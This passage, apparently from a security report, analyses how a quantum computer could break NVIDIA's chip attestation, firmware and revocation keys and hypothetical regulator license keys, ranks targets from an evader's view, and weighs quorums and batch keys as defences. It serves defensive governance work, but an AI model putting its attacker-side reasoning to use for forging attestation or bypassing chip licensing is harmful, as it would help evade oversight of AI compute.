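| Provisioner | NVIDIA, factories | Device identity certificates | Any number of false chips of one model |
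| Device | One chip | That chip's attestation certificate | Impersonating that chip |
| Attestation | One chip | That chip's reports | Impersonating that chip until its firmware changes |
| Reference-measurement | NVIDIA | Lists of approved firmware hashes | Altered firmware that passes as approved |
| Revocation-status | NVIDIA | Answers about certificates | Revoked chips that pass as valid |
| Result-signing | NVIDIA's attestation service | Results of completed checks | A false "pass" for any chip |

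### Why a provisioner key may be enough

Suppose an evader needs 10,000 chips to appear at an approved site and has recovered one provisioner key. An ordinary computer can generate 10,000 new key pairs and sign a device identity certificate for each within minutes. The evader can then forge reports just as with a recovered device key. When the verifier follows the chain upwards, it finds NVIDIA's genuine provisioner, model and root certificates. The only forged NVIDIA signature is on the device identity certificate, and the verifier cannot tell it from a real one.

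An attacker with the root key would have more work to do than one with a provisioner's key, and might be easier to catch. To forge a chip's certificate chain from the root, the attacker would also have to create false model and provisioner certificates, or recover a key lower in the chain. NVIDIA has few genuine intermediate certificates, so a verifier could keep a list of them and reject any others. That check would not stop someone using a genuine provisioner's key.

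The root key has a wider reach because it covers every model beneath it, and its holder can create new intermediates after NVIDIA revokes old ones. But an evader hiding a single cluster needs only one model, and if the provisioner keys use P-384, a surface-code machine could recover a few more of them in about an hour each. Strengthening only the root key would therefore still let the evader attack the provisioner keys, which is the easiest route.

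NVIDIA could respond by revoking the provisioner's certificate, but this would also invalidate every genuine chip certified with that key. A product generation may include 3 to 5 million chips. If four provisioners had each certified a quarter of them, revoking one certificate would make about a million genuine chips fail attestation to expose 10,000 false ones.

### The keys that approve firmware

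NVIDIA publishes its approved firmware hashes in signed files called reference integrity manifests. The verifier reads the driver version and the VBIOS version (the firmware stored on the graphics board) from the chip's report, then downloads a manifest for each. A wiki page at the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, describes the manifest service as public, with a separate file for each product and firmware version. Every manifest has its own certificate chain, under a different root from the one for device identities.

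For products that use a newer manifest format, NVIDIA's *COSE Validation* describes a three-level chain: a root, an authority for each product, and the key that signs the manifests. As with device identities, an attacker could start at any level. Recovering the lowest key would be enough to approve altered firmware for the products it covers.

Approving altered firmware helps an evader only if the chip will run it, which normally requires the firmware-signing key as well as the key used for approval. An evader who invents chips needs neither key, because an invented chip can report the genuine values.

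The pair of keys becomes more useful to an attacker when verifiers keep a good registry of chips. Invented chips would fail because they are not on it, but real chips running altered firmware would pass under their own names and with their own device keys. The attacker would need to recover only two keys, however many chips were involved.

The forged manifest also has to reach the verifier. A regulator that downloads manifests from NVIDIA over a protected connection would receive the genuine one, unless the attacker could also impersonate NVIDIA's server. Local copies are an easier target. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores manifests and revocation answers on the customer's premises, including at sites cut off from the internet. If the regulator relied on a store run by the operator it was inspecting, the operator could replace the genuine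 manifest with the forged one. The regulator could prevent this by keeping its own hashes of the approved manifests.

### The keys that answer whether a certificate is revoked

NVIDIA's revocation service answers queries that identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number. It returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service has covered the H100's device and manifest certificates since July 2023.

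NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows a full example of a query and its answer, including the certificate for the key that signed the answer. That certificate contains the P-384 public key, which is all that Shor's algorithm needs to derive the private key. The answer was valid for one day and the certificate for three years. The authority that issued the signing key's certificate belongs to the H100's reference-value chain and also issued the certificate in the query. The key therefore probably signs answers only about that authority's certificates, and other keys would cover the device identities.

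An attacker who recovered the right key could forge a report that a revoked chip was in good standing. This could let through, for example, a chip that NVIDIA had revoked after finding it in a smuggled shipment. The attacker would again have to get the forged report to the verifier, which is hard when the verifier queries NVIDIA directly and easy when the chip's owner supplies stored reports. The attacker could also use the key to make someone else's valid chip appear revoked.

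NVIDIA would have trouble revoking this key. Its certificate carries an "OCSP No Check" flag, which means verification software need not check whether the certificate has been revoked. Without the flag, checking one revocation response could lead to an endless series of further queries. But software that follows the flag would trust the key even after an attacker recovered it, until the certificate expired, unless NVIDIA told verifiers to reject it some other way.

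### Results that someone else has checked

Many verifiers don't check the certificates themselves. When a customer asks Intel's service to attest a GPU, Intel normally forwards the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA sends back a signed result, and Intel verifies the signature and includes the result in its own signed result. A regulator that read only the final document would be trusting both companies' signing keys.

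Someone who recovered the key that signs NVIDIA's results could sign a "pass" for chips that don't exist, without forging any certificate. The false result would be hard to use against Intel's service, which gets results directly from NVIDIA. It would be much easier to use if owners collected their own results and sent them to a regulator. Intel also offers a local verifier that checks the GPU evidence itself, but it still gets its manifests and revocation answers from NVIDIA.

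### How long the certificates last

The published validity periods range from three years to no expiry at all.

| Certificate | Key type | Valid | Where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell device identity chain | Not given | No expiry (31 December 9999) | Intel sample result |
| Blackwell driver manifest | Not given | Until 8 December 2027 | Intel sample result |
| Blackwell VBIOS manifest | Not given | Until 17 October 2027 | Intel sample result |
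| H100 revocation-status key | P-384 | 31 October 2023 to 31 October 2026 | NVIDIA example |
| ConnectX-7 network card, manifest signer | P-384 | 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2039 | IETF wiki page |

By convention, an expiry year of 9999 means that a certificate has no planned end date. Intel's sample gives one date for the whole device chain, so it doesn't show whether every certificate in the chain lasts that long.

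NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists P-384 for every component that signs measurements in a GB200 switch tray. The authority that issued the H100's revocation-status certificate signed it with two 48-byte numbers, the length that P-384 produces. The GPU's device chain probably uses the same curve, but this is an inference. If so, a surface-code machine could recover the root, model and provisioner keys in an afternoon. A neutral-atom machine that took a month for each key would need about three months, still a short time compared with a certificate that never expires.

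The manifest certificates for Blackwell will probably expire before a CRQC exists, and NVIDIA can sign new manifests with a different type of key. The ConnectX-7 certificate and the device chain could still be valid when a CRQC exists. Expiry is easy to handle for firmware but hard for hardware. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends updating the driver or VBIOS if a manifest's certificate has expired, and replacing the device if the device's own certificate has expired.

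### Replacing a root

Trust in a firmware-signing key is fixed in the chip, and an evader who owns the chip can refuse every update. Verifiers store the root certificate themselves, and they have every reason to update it because they want to reject false chips. NVIDIA's Python verification software keeps the device root in an ordinary file, and NVIDIA advises users who lose the file to reinstall the software. A new version could replace the root on every verifier's computer within days.

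In 2011, intruders used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue hundreds of fraudulent website certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's roots within days of the discovery. Browsers then rejected its genuine certificates too, so the Dutch government, which was a customer, had to replace certificates on its own websites.

NVIDIA would face the same problem with millions of chips. It would have to replace its root, model and provisioner keys, because an attacker who had recovered the old root key could recover the other two just as easily. The new provisioner key would then have to certify every chip already sold. If NVIDIA only had a new root key sign a new certificate for the existing model key, every signature below would remain valid, but the model and provisioner keys would still be vulnerable.

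An ordinary server making a thousand signatures a second could produce 10 million certificates in less than three hours. Installing them on the chips, however, might be impossible. On BlueField-3, a networking processor, the top three certificates are part of the firmware image, but NVIDIA writes the device's own certificate into write-protected memory during production, according to its *BlueField-3 Certificates*. A GPU built the same way would keep presenting its old certificate for as long as it was in use.

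However, a certificate is not secret and doesn't have to be stored on the chip. The verifier could look up the replacement in an online directory, just as it already gets three of the five certificates from the driver. The device key would stay the same, so an attacker could still recover it, but would have to break each chip's key separately. On BlueField-3, customers can also install their own certificate chains in spare slots. By contrast, the external security chips on NVIDIA's boards accept only certificates that lead to an NVIDIA root (NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026)).

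The harder problem is knowing which chips should get new certificates. If NVIDIA accepted old certificates as proof of identity, forged certificates for chips that don't exist would pass too. The company needs a record of the public keys it certified, made before anyone could forge its certificates. With that record, it could reissue certificates without contacting the chips. Otherwise, it would have to inspect the chips physically or trace them through its customers.

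During the changeover, verifiers would need a way to treat old certificates with caution without shutting out every honest owner. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* already lists a warning for certificates whose revocation reason is "CERT_HOLD", normally a temporary suspension. A regulator could give chips on hold a limited time to obtain replacement certificates.

### Lists of issued certificates and public logs

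The same record would let verifiers reject invented chips before any root had to be replaced. The existing revocation service cannot do this, because the internet standard for such services allows a "good" answer for any serial number that hasn't been revoked, even if the authority never issued a certificate with that number. Even if the service answered "good" only for issued certificates, a forger could copy the serial number of a genuine chip and receive the answer for that chip, because the query contains the serial number but not the public key. The verifier has to compare the whole certificate, or at least its public key, with the one in the record.

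Sales records work best as a check on individual chips. If the evader invented 10,000 chips in a generation of 3 to 5 million, the total would rise by only 0.2 to 0.3%, an increase that could easily go unnoticed among returned, broken and unsold units. But an inspector who looked up each chip's identity would find that the 10,000 had no buyer.

Public logs would make a forged copy of NVIDIA's record easier to detect. Chrome and Safari already require evidence that website certificates have been submitted to such logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. A chip manufacturer could log device identity certificates as it issues them, and verifiers would reject any certificate missing from the logs.

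The usual design is a tree of hashes. The log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one top hash remains. To prove that one certificate is among 10 million, the log supplies 24 hashes, or 768 bytes with SHA-256. The verifier combines them with the certificate and checks that the result equals the top hash. Changing or removing an entry would change the top hash, and Shor's algorithm does not help an attacker find a substitute that produces the same one.

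The log operator's signature on the top hash is vulnerable if it uses RSA or an elliptic curve. An attacker who recovered the signing key could show one regulator a false log that included the invented chips. Regulators could detect this by comparing top hashes. A top hash that a regulator saved before CRQCs existed would remain reliable without any signature, and would cover every chip logged by the time it was saved.

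A log does not prevent forgery unless someone checks its entries. An attacker with a provisioner key could submit false certificates, and a log that checked only signatures would accept them. NVIDIA would have to compare new entries with its production records and report any that didn't match. A public log would also show competitors how many chips the company makes. Logging only hashes of the certificates would hide their details but not their number. Dummy entries would hide the number, but they would also stop outsiders from comparing the size of the log with sales.

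## How an attacker would choose among the keys

The operator of an early quantum computer would have far more keys to attack than time to break them, and so would have to rank them. A simple rule weighs what a key is worth against the machine time it costs:

score = reach × period × chance of staying undetected ÷ break time

Reach is measured in chips. The period is the number of years until the key's owner would replace it on schedule or the chips would wear out, if nobody suspected anything. The third factor is the chance of staying undetected for that whole period. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of chip-years without governance, and dividing that by the break time gives the chip-years gained per hour of machine time.

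The rule is rough. It gives no value to a forgery discovered after three years, although the attacker would have had three years' use of it. It also assumes that the attacker wants every chip the key can affect.

### Four keys compared

The table applies the rule to one key of each kind, assuming a superconducting surface-code machine that would take about an hour to break a P-384 key and two weeks (336 hours) to break an RSA-3072 key. The break times are extrapolated from published designs, and the reach figures are rough estimates based on shipment counts and forecasts. The periods and probabilities are guesses made for this example, because nobody has data on them.

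The firmware-signing key is the one for NVIDIA's Hopper chips. Owners can keep the old key on their chips by refusing updates, so it is assumed to last six years, with an even chance that attestation exposes the altered firmware. The license key belongs to a hypothetical regulator that licenses the roughly 10 million AI chips outside the United States and changes its key every year. Forged licenses would have a good chance of going unnoticed because chips would check them offline. Forgeries made with NVIDIA's root key are given a low chance of going unnoticed because a comparison with sales records would expose invented chips.

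| Key | Reach (chips) | Period (years) | Chance undetected | Chip-years gained | Break time (hours) | Score (chip-years per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root, probably P-384 | 10 million | 4 | 25% | 10 million | 1 | 10 million |
| License, assumed P-384 | 10 million | 1 | 80% | 8 million | 1 | 8 million |
| Firmware-signing, RSA-3072 | 4 million | 6 | 50% | 12 million | 336 | 36,000 |
| Device, probably P-384 | 1 | 4 | 90% | 3.6 | 1 | 3.6 |

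The firmware-signing key is worth the most of the four, but it ranks third because it takes 336 times as long to break as the others. It still scores about 10,000 times higher than the device key.

### Assumptions that change the order

Several of these guesses could easily be wrong, and some changes would reorder the list.

| Changed assumption | New score | New order |
|---|---|---|
| The firmware-signing key is P-384, as Blackwell's seems to be | Firmware 12 million | Firmware, root, license, device |
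| Verifiers look up every chip in sales records, cutting the root key's chance to 5% | Root 2 million | License, root, firmware, device |
| The license key is fixed in the chip's circuits and lasts six years | License 48 million | License, root, firmware, device |
| No regulator issues licenses, as today | License 0 | Root, firmware, device |
| Nobody checks for duplicate identities, so one device key serves 10,000 machines | Device 36,000 | Root, license, then firmware and device about level |

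The key type has the largest effect on the attacker's choice. On the surface-code machine, Hopper's firmware-signing key would have to be worth 280 times more to be as attractive a target as the root key. A neutral-atom machine would take about a month to break a P-384 key and nine months to break an RSA-3072 key, so the firmware-signing key would need to be worth only 7.5 times more.

A key's value also depends on how many chips the attacker needs it to cover. An evader with 10,000 chips gains nothing extra from a key that covers 10 million. Capping every key's reach at 10,000 chips cuts the root key's score to 10,000 and the license key's to 8,000. Hopper's firmware-signing key drops to 89, only about 25 times the score of a device key. A shared key's full reach is useful only to an attacker who would supply many evaders, such as a government that wanted to free its whole industry from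 the rules.

The rule suits an operator who has time for only one key. An operator who meant to break all the shared keys in turn would compare how much a month's delay would lose on each. On the figures above, that is about 670,000 chip-years for the license key, 210,000 for the root key and 170,000 for the firmware-signing key. The license key would therefore go first, even though its score is lower than the root key's. On the neutral-atom machine, breaking the license key, the root key and then the firmware-signing key would gain about 27 million chip-years in total. Starting with the firmware-signing key would gain under 20 million, because the license key would be close to its yearly replacement when the machine reached it.

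### One computation, years of use

Babbush and colleagues call an attack "on-setup" when a single quantum computation on a fixed public number built into a protocol gives the attacker an exploit that can be reused indefinitely. Some cryptocurrency systems, for example, begin with a ceremony in which the participants create public parameters from a secret and then throw the secret away. Shor's algorithm could recover that secret from the parameters, and an ordinary computer could then exploit it repeatedly. Tornado Cash, a service for anonymous payments, is vulnerable to this kind of attack, but Bitcoin is not.

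A signing key doesn't strictly belong to this class, because it isn't a protocol parameter and its owner can normally replace it. However, a license key fixed in a chip's circuits comes very close. One quantum computation would produce the matching 48-byte private key, and an ordinary server could then sign licenses for as long as any of the chips still worked.

An attacker therefore needs the quantum computer only briefly. An evader could buy an hour or two on someone else's machine, or get the recovered key from an ally who owned one. The machine's operator would also lose control of the result, because anyone who copied the 48-byte key could use it without a quantum computer.

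### Signing keys or silent decryption

The rule compares signing keys with each other, but an operator might prefer to use the machine for reading secrets. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare set out both sides of this question in a post of 7 April. Cloudflare (2026) argues that early quantum computers will be scarce and expensive, so attackers will go after long-lived keys that unlock valuable assets or lasting access, such as the keys for root and code-signing certificates. Whoever recovers one of these keys keeps that access until someone notices or revokes the key. Cloudflare is certain that attackers will choose these keys when each key is slow and expensive to break, as it expects with the first neutral-atom machines.

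The same post reaches the opposite conclusion for fast machines. An adversary who could break keys quickly might spend all the machine's time decrypting recorded traffic, because that happens entirely on the attacker's own premises and nobody would be able to tell. A forged signature has to reach someone who may examine it later. Sophie Schmieg, a cryptographer at Google, compares this to the Allies' breaking of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War.

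Silent decryption's main weakness is that it needs many separate attacks. Connections on the modern web usually agree on a new temporary key each time, so breaking one key exposes only one connection. At 80 keys a day, a fast machine could open about 29,000 recorded connections a year. That might satisfy an intelligence agency that knew which connections carried diplomatic messages, but it is a negligible share of all traffic. Educated Guesswork's *How to manage a quantum computing emergency* similarly argues that if a costly attack must be repeated for every connection, those carrying people's credit card numbers probably aren't worth attacking.

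Defenders have also moved faster on encryption than on signatures. By April 2026, over 65% of human traffic reaching Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, so a quantum computer could not decrypt it even if an adversary had recorded it. Cloudflare doesn't expect to finish replacing its signatures until 2029.

*PQC Signature Migration Before Encryption*, an essay by a security consultant, argues that forgery is the greater danger because decrypting old traffic does limited harm, one session at a time, while a forged signing key gives access to every system that trusts it. But the essay concedes that confidentiality may matter more to intelligence agencies. These agencies are among the likelier owners of an early machine.

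The ranking rule leaves out the risk that a forgery will reveal a machine its owner wants to keep secret. Suppose an undetected forgery is worth *V*, and that if it is discovered the owner loses *S*, the value of everything the machine could still have read in secret. If *P* is the chance of staying undetected, forging is worthwhile only when *P* × *V* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *S*. For the root key, where *P* is 25%, the forgery would have to be worth more than three times as much as the secrets. For the firmware-signing key, at 50%, it would have to be worth more than the secrets. For the license key, at 80%, just over a quarter as much would be enough, so a secretive owner might choose it over the root key despite its lower score.

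### Three precedents with ordinary computers

Attackers with limited computing power have made similar choices before. In 2009, Texas Instruments' graphing calculators loaded only operating systems that the company had signed with 512-bit RSA keys. Benjamin Moody, a hobbyist who posted as FloppusMaximus (2009), broke the key for the TI-83 Plus by factoring its public number on one dual-core home computer. This took 1,745 hours, or nearly 73 days, which is between the neutral-atom estimates for a P-384 key and an RSA-3072 key.

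Vincent's *TI-83 Plus OS Signing Key Cracked* (2009) reports that once the key was broken, owners could sign any operating system they liked and load it without extra software. The same key covered the Silver Edition. The TI-84 Plus used a different key, which volunteers broke within a month by pooling their computers. Schneier on Security's *Texas Instruments Signing Keys Broken* lists nine models whose operating-system keys had been broken. The time needed to break a key shaped the choice of targets. Moody assumed that the newer TI-Nspire used 1,024-bit keys and guessed that his computer would need about 4 million years to factor one.

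The Texas Instruments calculator case is the closest precedent to an owner evading the controls on an AI chip. The hobbyists wanted to run their own software on their own devices (Gilmore (2009), in *EFF Warns Texas Instruments to Stop Harassing Calculator Hobbyists*), and the public key they attacked was in the calculators' permanent startup memory. Unlike a state, they had no reason to hide their success. They published the private keys, and Texas Instruments' legal threats came too late to keep them secret.

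The makers of Flame, an espionage program that researchers found in May 2012, mostly on computers in Iran, forged a signature in order to spy. Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed the method in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*. The attackers prepared two certificates with the same hash under MD5, an old and broken hash function. A Microsoft service that issued software licenses signed the harmless one, and the signature was also valid for the other, which let its holder sign code. Flame could then spread to other machines as a Windows update that every version of Windows trusted.

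Fillinger and Stevens estimated that each pair of certificates took about 40,000 core-hours to compute, or three days on about 560 processor cores. The attackers probably needed many pairs, because the security researcher Alexander Sotirov found that they had only a one-millisecond window to get the right certificate. He estimated the total cost at 10 to 100 times the $20,000 that an earlier forgery by academic researchers would have cost on rented computers, according to Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says*. That is $200,000 to $2 million. In his slides, *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame*, Sotirov left open whether the attackers had a bigger cluster, a faster method, or a location near Microsoft's server that let them time their requests better.

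The forged certificate could have worked against any Windows computer, but the attackers picked their targets individually, and Flame went undetected for at least two years. Malware experts were nearly certain that a state was behind it. The case suggests that a state can use a forgery and stay hidden if it uses the forgery sparingly. It also shows that attackers can lose the use of a forgery once it is discovered, because Microsoft invalidated that part of its certificate system soon after Flame was found.

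In a third case, an attacker could break many connections without being noticed. Many servers once protected connections with Diffie-Hellman, which lets two computers agree on a secret key using a large public prime number. Millions of servers shared a small number of primes, and most of the work in breaking an exchange depends only on the prime. In 2015, the researchers behind the Logjam attack spent a week on computations for a single 512-bit prime, after which they could take about a minute to break any connection that used it.

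Researchers estimated in 2015 that the hardware to prepare an attack on one 1,024-bit prime each year would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they later reduced this to roughly $13 million. Breaking the most common prime would have let an eavesdropper read traffic to 18% of the million most popular websites. Breaking another would have exposed traffic to 66% of one widely used kind of private network and 26% of the servers that administrators log in to remotely. Leaked documents on the US National Security Agency are consistent with such a break but don't prove one.

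Logjam shows that one computation can let an attacker silently decrypt an enormous number of connections. A quantum computer attacking elliptic-curve exchanges benefits much less from reusing its work. Reusing the first half of the attack saves at most half the work for each further key, whereas reuse in Logjam cut the time from a week to a minute. The closest quantum equivalent is breaking a signing key that many devices trust.

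None of these cases can settle whether a secretive attacker would rather forge or decrypt, because a successful programme of silent decryption would leave no case to study. The world knows about the calculators because Moody announced his result, and about Flame because somebody found it.

### Rival targets

An attacker would weigh chip governance keys against everything else a quantum computer could attack. For a thief, the most obvious target is cryptocurrency. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins secured by scripts that reveal the public key, and up to 2.3 million dormant and vulnerable coins in all, worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Each key takes only about a third as long to break as a P-384 key. Nobody can reverse the theft, though everyone can see the coins move. If governments legalised the recovery of abandoned coins as "digital salvage", one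 of the options Babbush and colleagues discuss, a company could take them openly. By comparison, a forged license only lets an evader use a cluster costing a few hundred million dollars.

A key that signs software updates would give a state much wider access than any chip key. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, a state broke into a software company's build system and planted malicious code in an update, which the company then signed and sent to 18,000 organisations. An attacker who had recovered the company's signing key could have produced a valid signature without months of infiltration. The signing key of a company that makes operating systems would give even wider access.

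An attacker with a fast machine would hardly have to choose. Breaking the root key and a license key would take about two hours, and the attacker could return to bitcoins or diplomatic cables the same day. A neutral-atom machine that needed a month for each P-384 key could break only 12 a year, so a chip license key would have to be among the 12 most valuable to the attacker. Hopper's RSA-3072 firmware-signing key would take nine months, so it would have to be worth as much as nine other keys together. Valsorda warns in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026) that even one broken key a month can be catastrophic, which is a reason to expect attackers with the slowest machines to use them on other targets.

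### Theft, smuggling and insiders

Breaking a governance key also has to gain an attacker more than easier ways around the rules would. Sharon Goldberg, a senior product director at Cloudflare, said in Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* that attackers look for the easiest weakness, and that few would need a quantum computer while software has unpatched flaws and employees click on malicious links. For that reason, she expects the first quantum attacks to target the highest-value keys.

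Smuggling chips into China is the cheapest route today, and it doesn't require forging a license because the chips run without one. Offline licensing would change this, since a smuggled chip would stop working once its allowance ran out. A license key is therefore worth attacking only if licensing works well enough that smuggling alone is no longer sufficient.

An attacker might also get a valid signature without the private key. In the Flame and SolarWinds attacks, the key's rightful owner unknowingly signed something for the attackers. Similarly, someone who bribed an official at a license regulator, or applied in the name of a company with a clean record, might obtain genuine licenses for a fraction of the cost of a quantum computer.

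These routes have limits that Shor's algorithm doesn't. An insider can confess or raise the price, and a fraudulent application yields only as many licenses as the regulator grants. Better conventional security would close off these routes but not the quantum attack, so the attack would become more valuable to anyone with a quantum computer capable of it.

### Who would own the first machine

Most of the companies that Babbush and colleagues name as building quantum computers are American. If one of them finished first, the most direct threat to American chip rules would be small, because the government that writes those rules would also have the most influence over the machine. A company that forged licenses would risk prosecution and losing its customers. An international agreement on AI chips would be more exposed, since any party with a quantum computer could be tempted to cheat.

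A government might build a machine in secret. In 2023 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein estimated a 50% chance that a secret quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2029, and a 50% chance that a public one would by 2032. Bernstein (2026) repeated the figures in April. They are one expert's judgement, and far more pessimistic than Gershteyn and Alber's estimate of about one in six for any such machine by 2035. If he is right about the gap, the owner of a secret machine could have about three years while others still trusted the old signatures. Cloudflare expects progress to disappear from public view, and reports that IBM's chief technology officer for quantum-safe products can't rule out attacks on a few high-value targets as early as 2029.

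Michele Mosca, a quantum computing researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the targets of a quantum computer's owner are hard to predict because they depend on what the owner wants. In the testimony, on openparliament.ca, he recalled that the Allies used what they learned from Enigma carefully so the Germans wouldn't find out it had been broken. An owner today would have a similar reason for caution. If people learned that somebody could forge signatures, companies and governments would rush to replace the vulnerable keys, and the other keys on the owner's list would become less useful.

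Forging licenses might not reveal the quantum computer, however, even if the regulator discovered the forgeries. Marc Stevens could identify the method behind Flame from a single certificate because constructing two files with the same hash leaves traces in them. Shor's algorithm recovers the real private key, so a forged license would look the same as one signed by a thief who had stolen the key. The regulator would probably suspect its own staff first. A state could also use the licenses only on its own territory, where foreign inspectors might never see the chips. Lindsay (2020) points out that a suitable machine could decrypt classified data as well as forge signatures, and the decryption would be the use worth hiding. On a fast machine, recovering a license key would take about an hour that the owner could otherwise spend on decryption.

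## Spreading trust over several keys

Designers can make a shared key less attractive to an attacker by requiring several signatures instead of one. How much this helps against a quantum computer depends on whether the signers hold shares of one private key or each have their own key.

### Shares of one key, or separate keys

A threshold signature lets any T of N holders sign together, while T − 1 dishonest holders cannot forge a signature. The survey *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (2026) notes that efficient versions exist for RSA and the common elliptic-curve signatures.

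A common way to split the private key uses school geometry. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to sign. A dealer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and gives the holders one point each, (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7, but one point alone leaves every number on the axis possible. Real schemes use enormous numbers, and the holders combine partial signatures instead of points, so nobody has to reassemble the key.

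When a private key is split so that two shares are needed to use it, a thief would have to steal from two holders. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm doesn't need the shares, because it can compute the private key from the group's single public key. Giving the holders fresh shares every month, a common defence against thieves who steal shares one at a time, doesn't help either, since the public key stays the same.

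In a multi-key quorum, each signer has a separate key pair. The chip has all n public keys and accepts a message only if it carries valid signatures for k of them, so an attacker must recover k private keys. Bitcoin's oldest multi-signature script works this way. Babbush and colleagues note that the computation needed to attack such transactions grows linearly with the number of signatures, but that the attacks are easy to run in parallel.

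Governance proposals often don't specify which method to use. Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each license, which either method would allow. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends a quorum of independent parties to prevent theft of the authorisation keys and gives multisignature as one example.

The two methods protect about equally well against theft, but a threshold signature is more convenient because the chip stores one public key and checks one signature, as it would with a single signer. A designer worried only about theft would therefore have good reason to choose threshold signatures, even though they give no protection against a CRQC.

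That convenience may not survive a move to post-quantum signatures. According to the survey, few threshold versions of these signatures exist, those that do are often less practical because they have large keys, large signatures or slow signing, and the standards process covers only ordinary signatures. Several regulators who wanted to sign with standard post-quantum schemes would probably need separate keys anyway.

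### The cheapest route

More than one set of keys may be enough to defeat a mechanism. The time needed to break a set is the sum of its keys' break times, and the mechanism is only as strong as the set that takes the least time to break. Requiring another signature on the same message adds a key to a set and so lengthens the attack, while accepting another key as an alternative creates a new set that may be faster to break.

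Suppose five regulators each hold a P-384 license key, and chips accept a license signed by any three. The five public keys are part of the firmware, as in Petrie's design, and one manufacturer's key signs the firmware. An attacker can break three license keys, or break the firmware-signing key and remove the license check. The table shows how long each attack would take on a superconducting surface-code machine that needs about an hour to break a P-384 key and 336 hours to break an RSA-3072 key.

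| License keys needed | Firmware-signing keys needed | Cost through licenses | Cost through firmware | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, P-384 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 3 of 5 | 1, P-384 | 3 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 3 of 5 | 1, RSA-3072 | 3 hours | 336 hours | 3 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5, P-384 | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |

If the firmware-signing key is P-384, as it seems to be on data-centre Blackwell chips, the regulators' quorum does not increase the quantum computer time an attack needs. The attack would take three hours only if firmware also needed three signatures. On Hopper, where the firmware-signing key is RSA-3072, the quorum triples the time. That would cut the license key's score in the ranking of targets from 8 million chip-years per hour to about 2.7 million, still more than 70 times the score of Hopper's firmware-signing key.

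A firmware quorum would have to cover the earliest stage that an owner can replace, because if a single key protected that stage, breaking it would be enough to bypass the rest. Covering that stage on NVIDIA's chips would require new hardware.

A chain of signatures can involve several keys without protecting a system as a quorum would, because an attacker may need to break only one of them. OpenTitan is an open design for security chips in which the chip's owner signs the bootloader and the operating-system kernel. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the chip's creator or its current owner must first endorse a new owner's keys. An attacker who recovered the creator's endorsement key could therefore endorse a false owner, whose signatures the chip would then accept, without breaking any other key.

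### How much delay several keys buy

With one machine, the time to defeat a quorum is the number of keys multiplied by the time to break each one. The table uses break times of 18 minutes and one hour for the fast machine, and 10 days and one month for a slow neutral-atom machine. The P-384 times are extrapolations.

| Keys to break | Fast machine, 256-bit curve | Fast machine, P-384 | Slow machine, 256-bit curve | Slow machine, P-384 |
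|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 minutes | 1 hour | 10 days | 1 month |
| 3 | 54 minutes | 3 hours | 30 days | 3 months |
| 10 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 100 days | 10 months |
| 100 | 30 hours | 4 days | 2.7 years | 8 years |

Even a small quorum helps against the slow machine. If a license needs three keys instead of one, the operator has to spend three months instead of one, and could have used the extra two months to break two other keys that might be worth more. Against the fast machine, requiring three keys only delays the operator by a few hours. Keeping the fast machine busy for six years, a reasonable working life for a chip, would take about 53,000 P-384 signatures on every license, or 5 megabytes. Keeping the slow machine busy for that long would take 72 signatures.

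Longer keys are another way to delay an attacker. Moving from a 256-bit curve to P-384 multiplies the attacker's time by about three, as much as a quorum of three would. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking a 1,024-bit curve would take roughly 64 times as long as breaking a 256-bit one and would need almost 5,000 logical qubits instead of 1,200 to 1,450. A quorum doesn't require the attacker to build a larger machine, because one machine can break the keys in turn. But Babbush and colleagues also warn that little time may pass between the first break of a 256-bit key and the first break of a 1,024-bit key.

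The type of key can matter more than the number. If a chip required one P-384 signature and one RSA-3072 signature, the fast machine would need 337 hours to break both keys, as long as it would need for a quorum of 337 P-384 keys. In a 3-of-5 quorum, the attacker would choose the easiest three keys, so at least three of the five would have to be RSA to force the attacker to break an RSA key. On the slow machine, RSA's advantage over P-384 shrinks to about nine to one. The advantage also depends on current estimates, and a better algorithm for breaking RSA would reduce it.

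Spreading trust over a very large number of keys does protect some systems. About a million validators vote on which transactions the cryptocurrency network Ethereum accepts. Babbush and colleagues calculate that an attacker with 20 fast machines would need more than nine months to recover the keys of two thirds of them. The estimate assumes that voting power is spread evenly, but a single pool, Lido, accounts for about 20% of the currency staked for voting. It would be much easier to attack the key-management systems of a few such pools instead.

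### A separate key for each batch or region

Giving each batch of chips its own key limits how many chips one key can unlock, but it offers little protection against an evader whose chips all come from one batch. Mixing the batches before sale would help. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sending each customer as random a selection of devices as possible, so that nobody can buy up a batch with a hidden flaw. If a manufacturer did this with 100 batch keys, an evader with a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 100 under each key. The fast machine would still need only about four days to recover all 100 keys. The slow one would unlock about 100 chips a month, so it would unlock fewer than half the cluster in four years.

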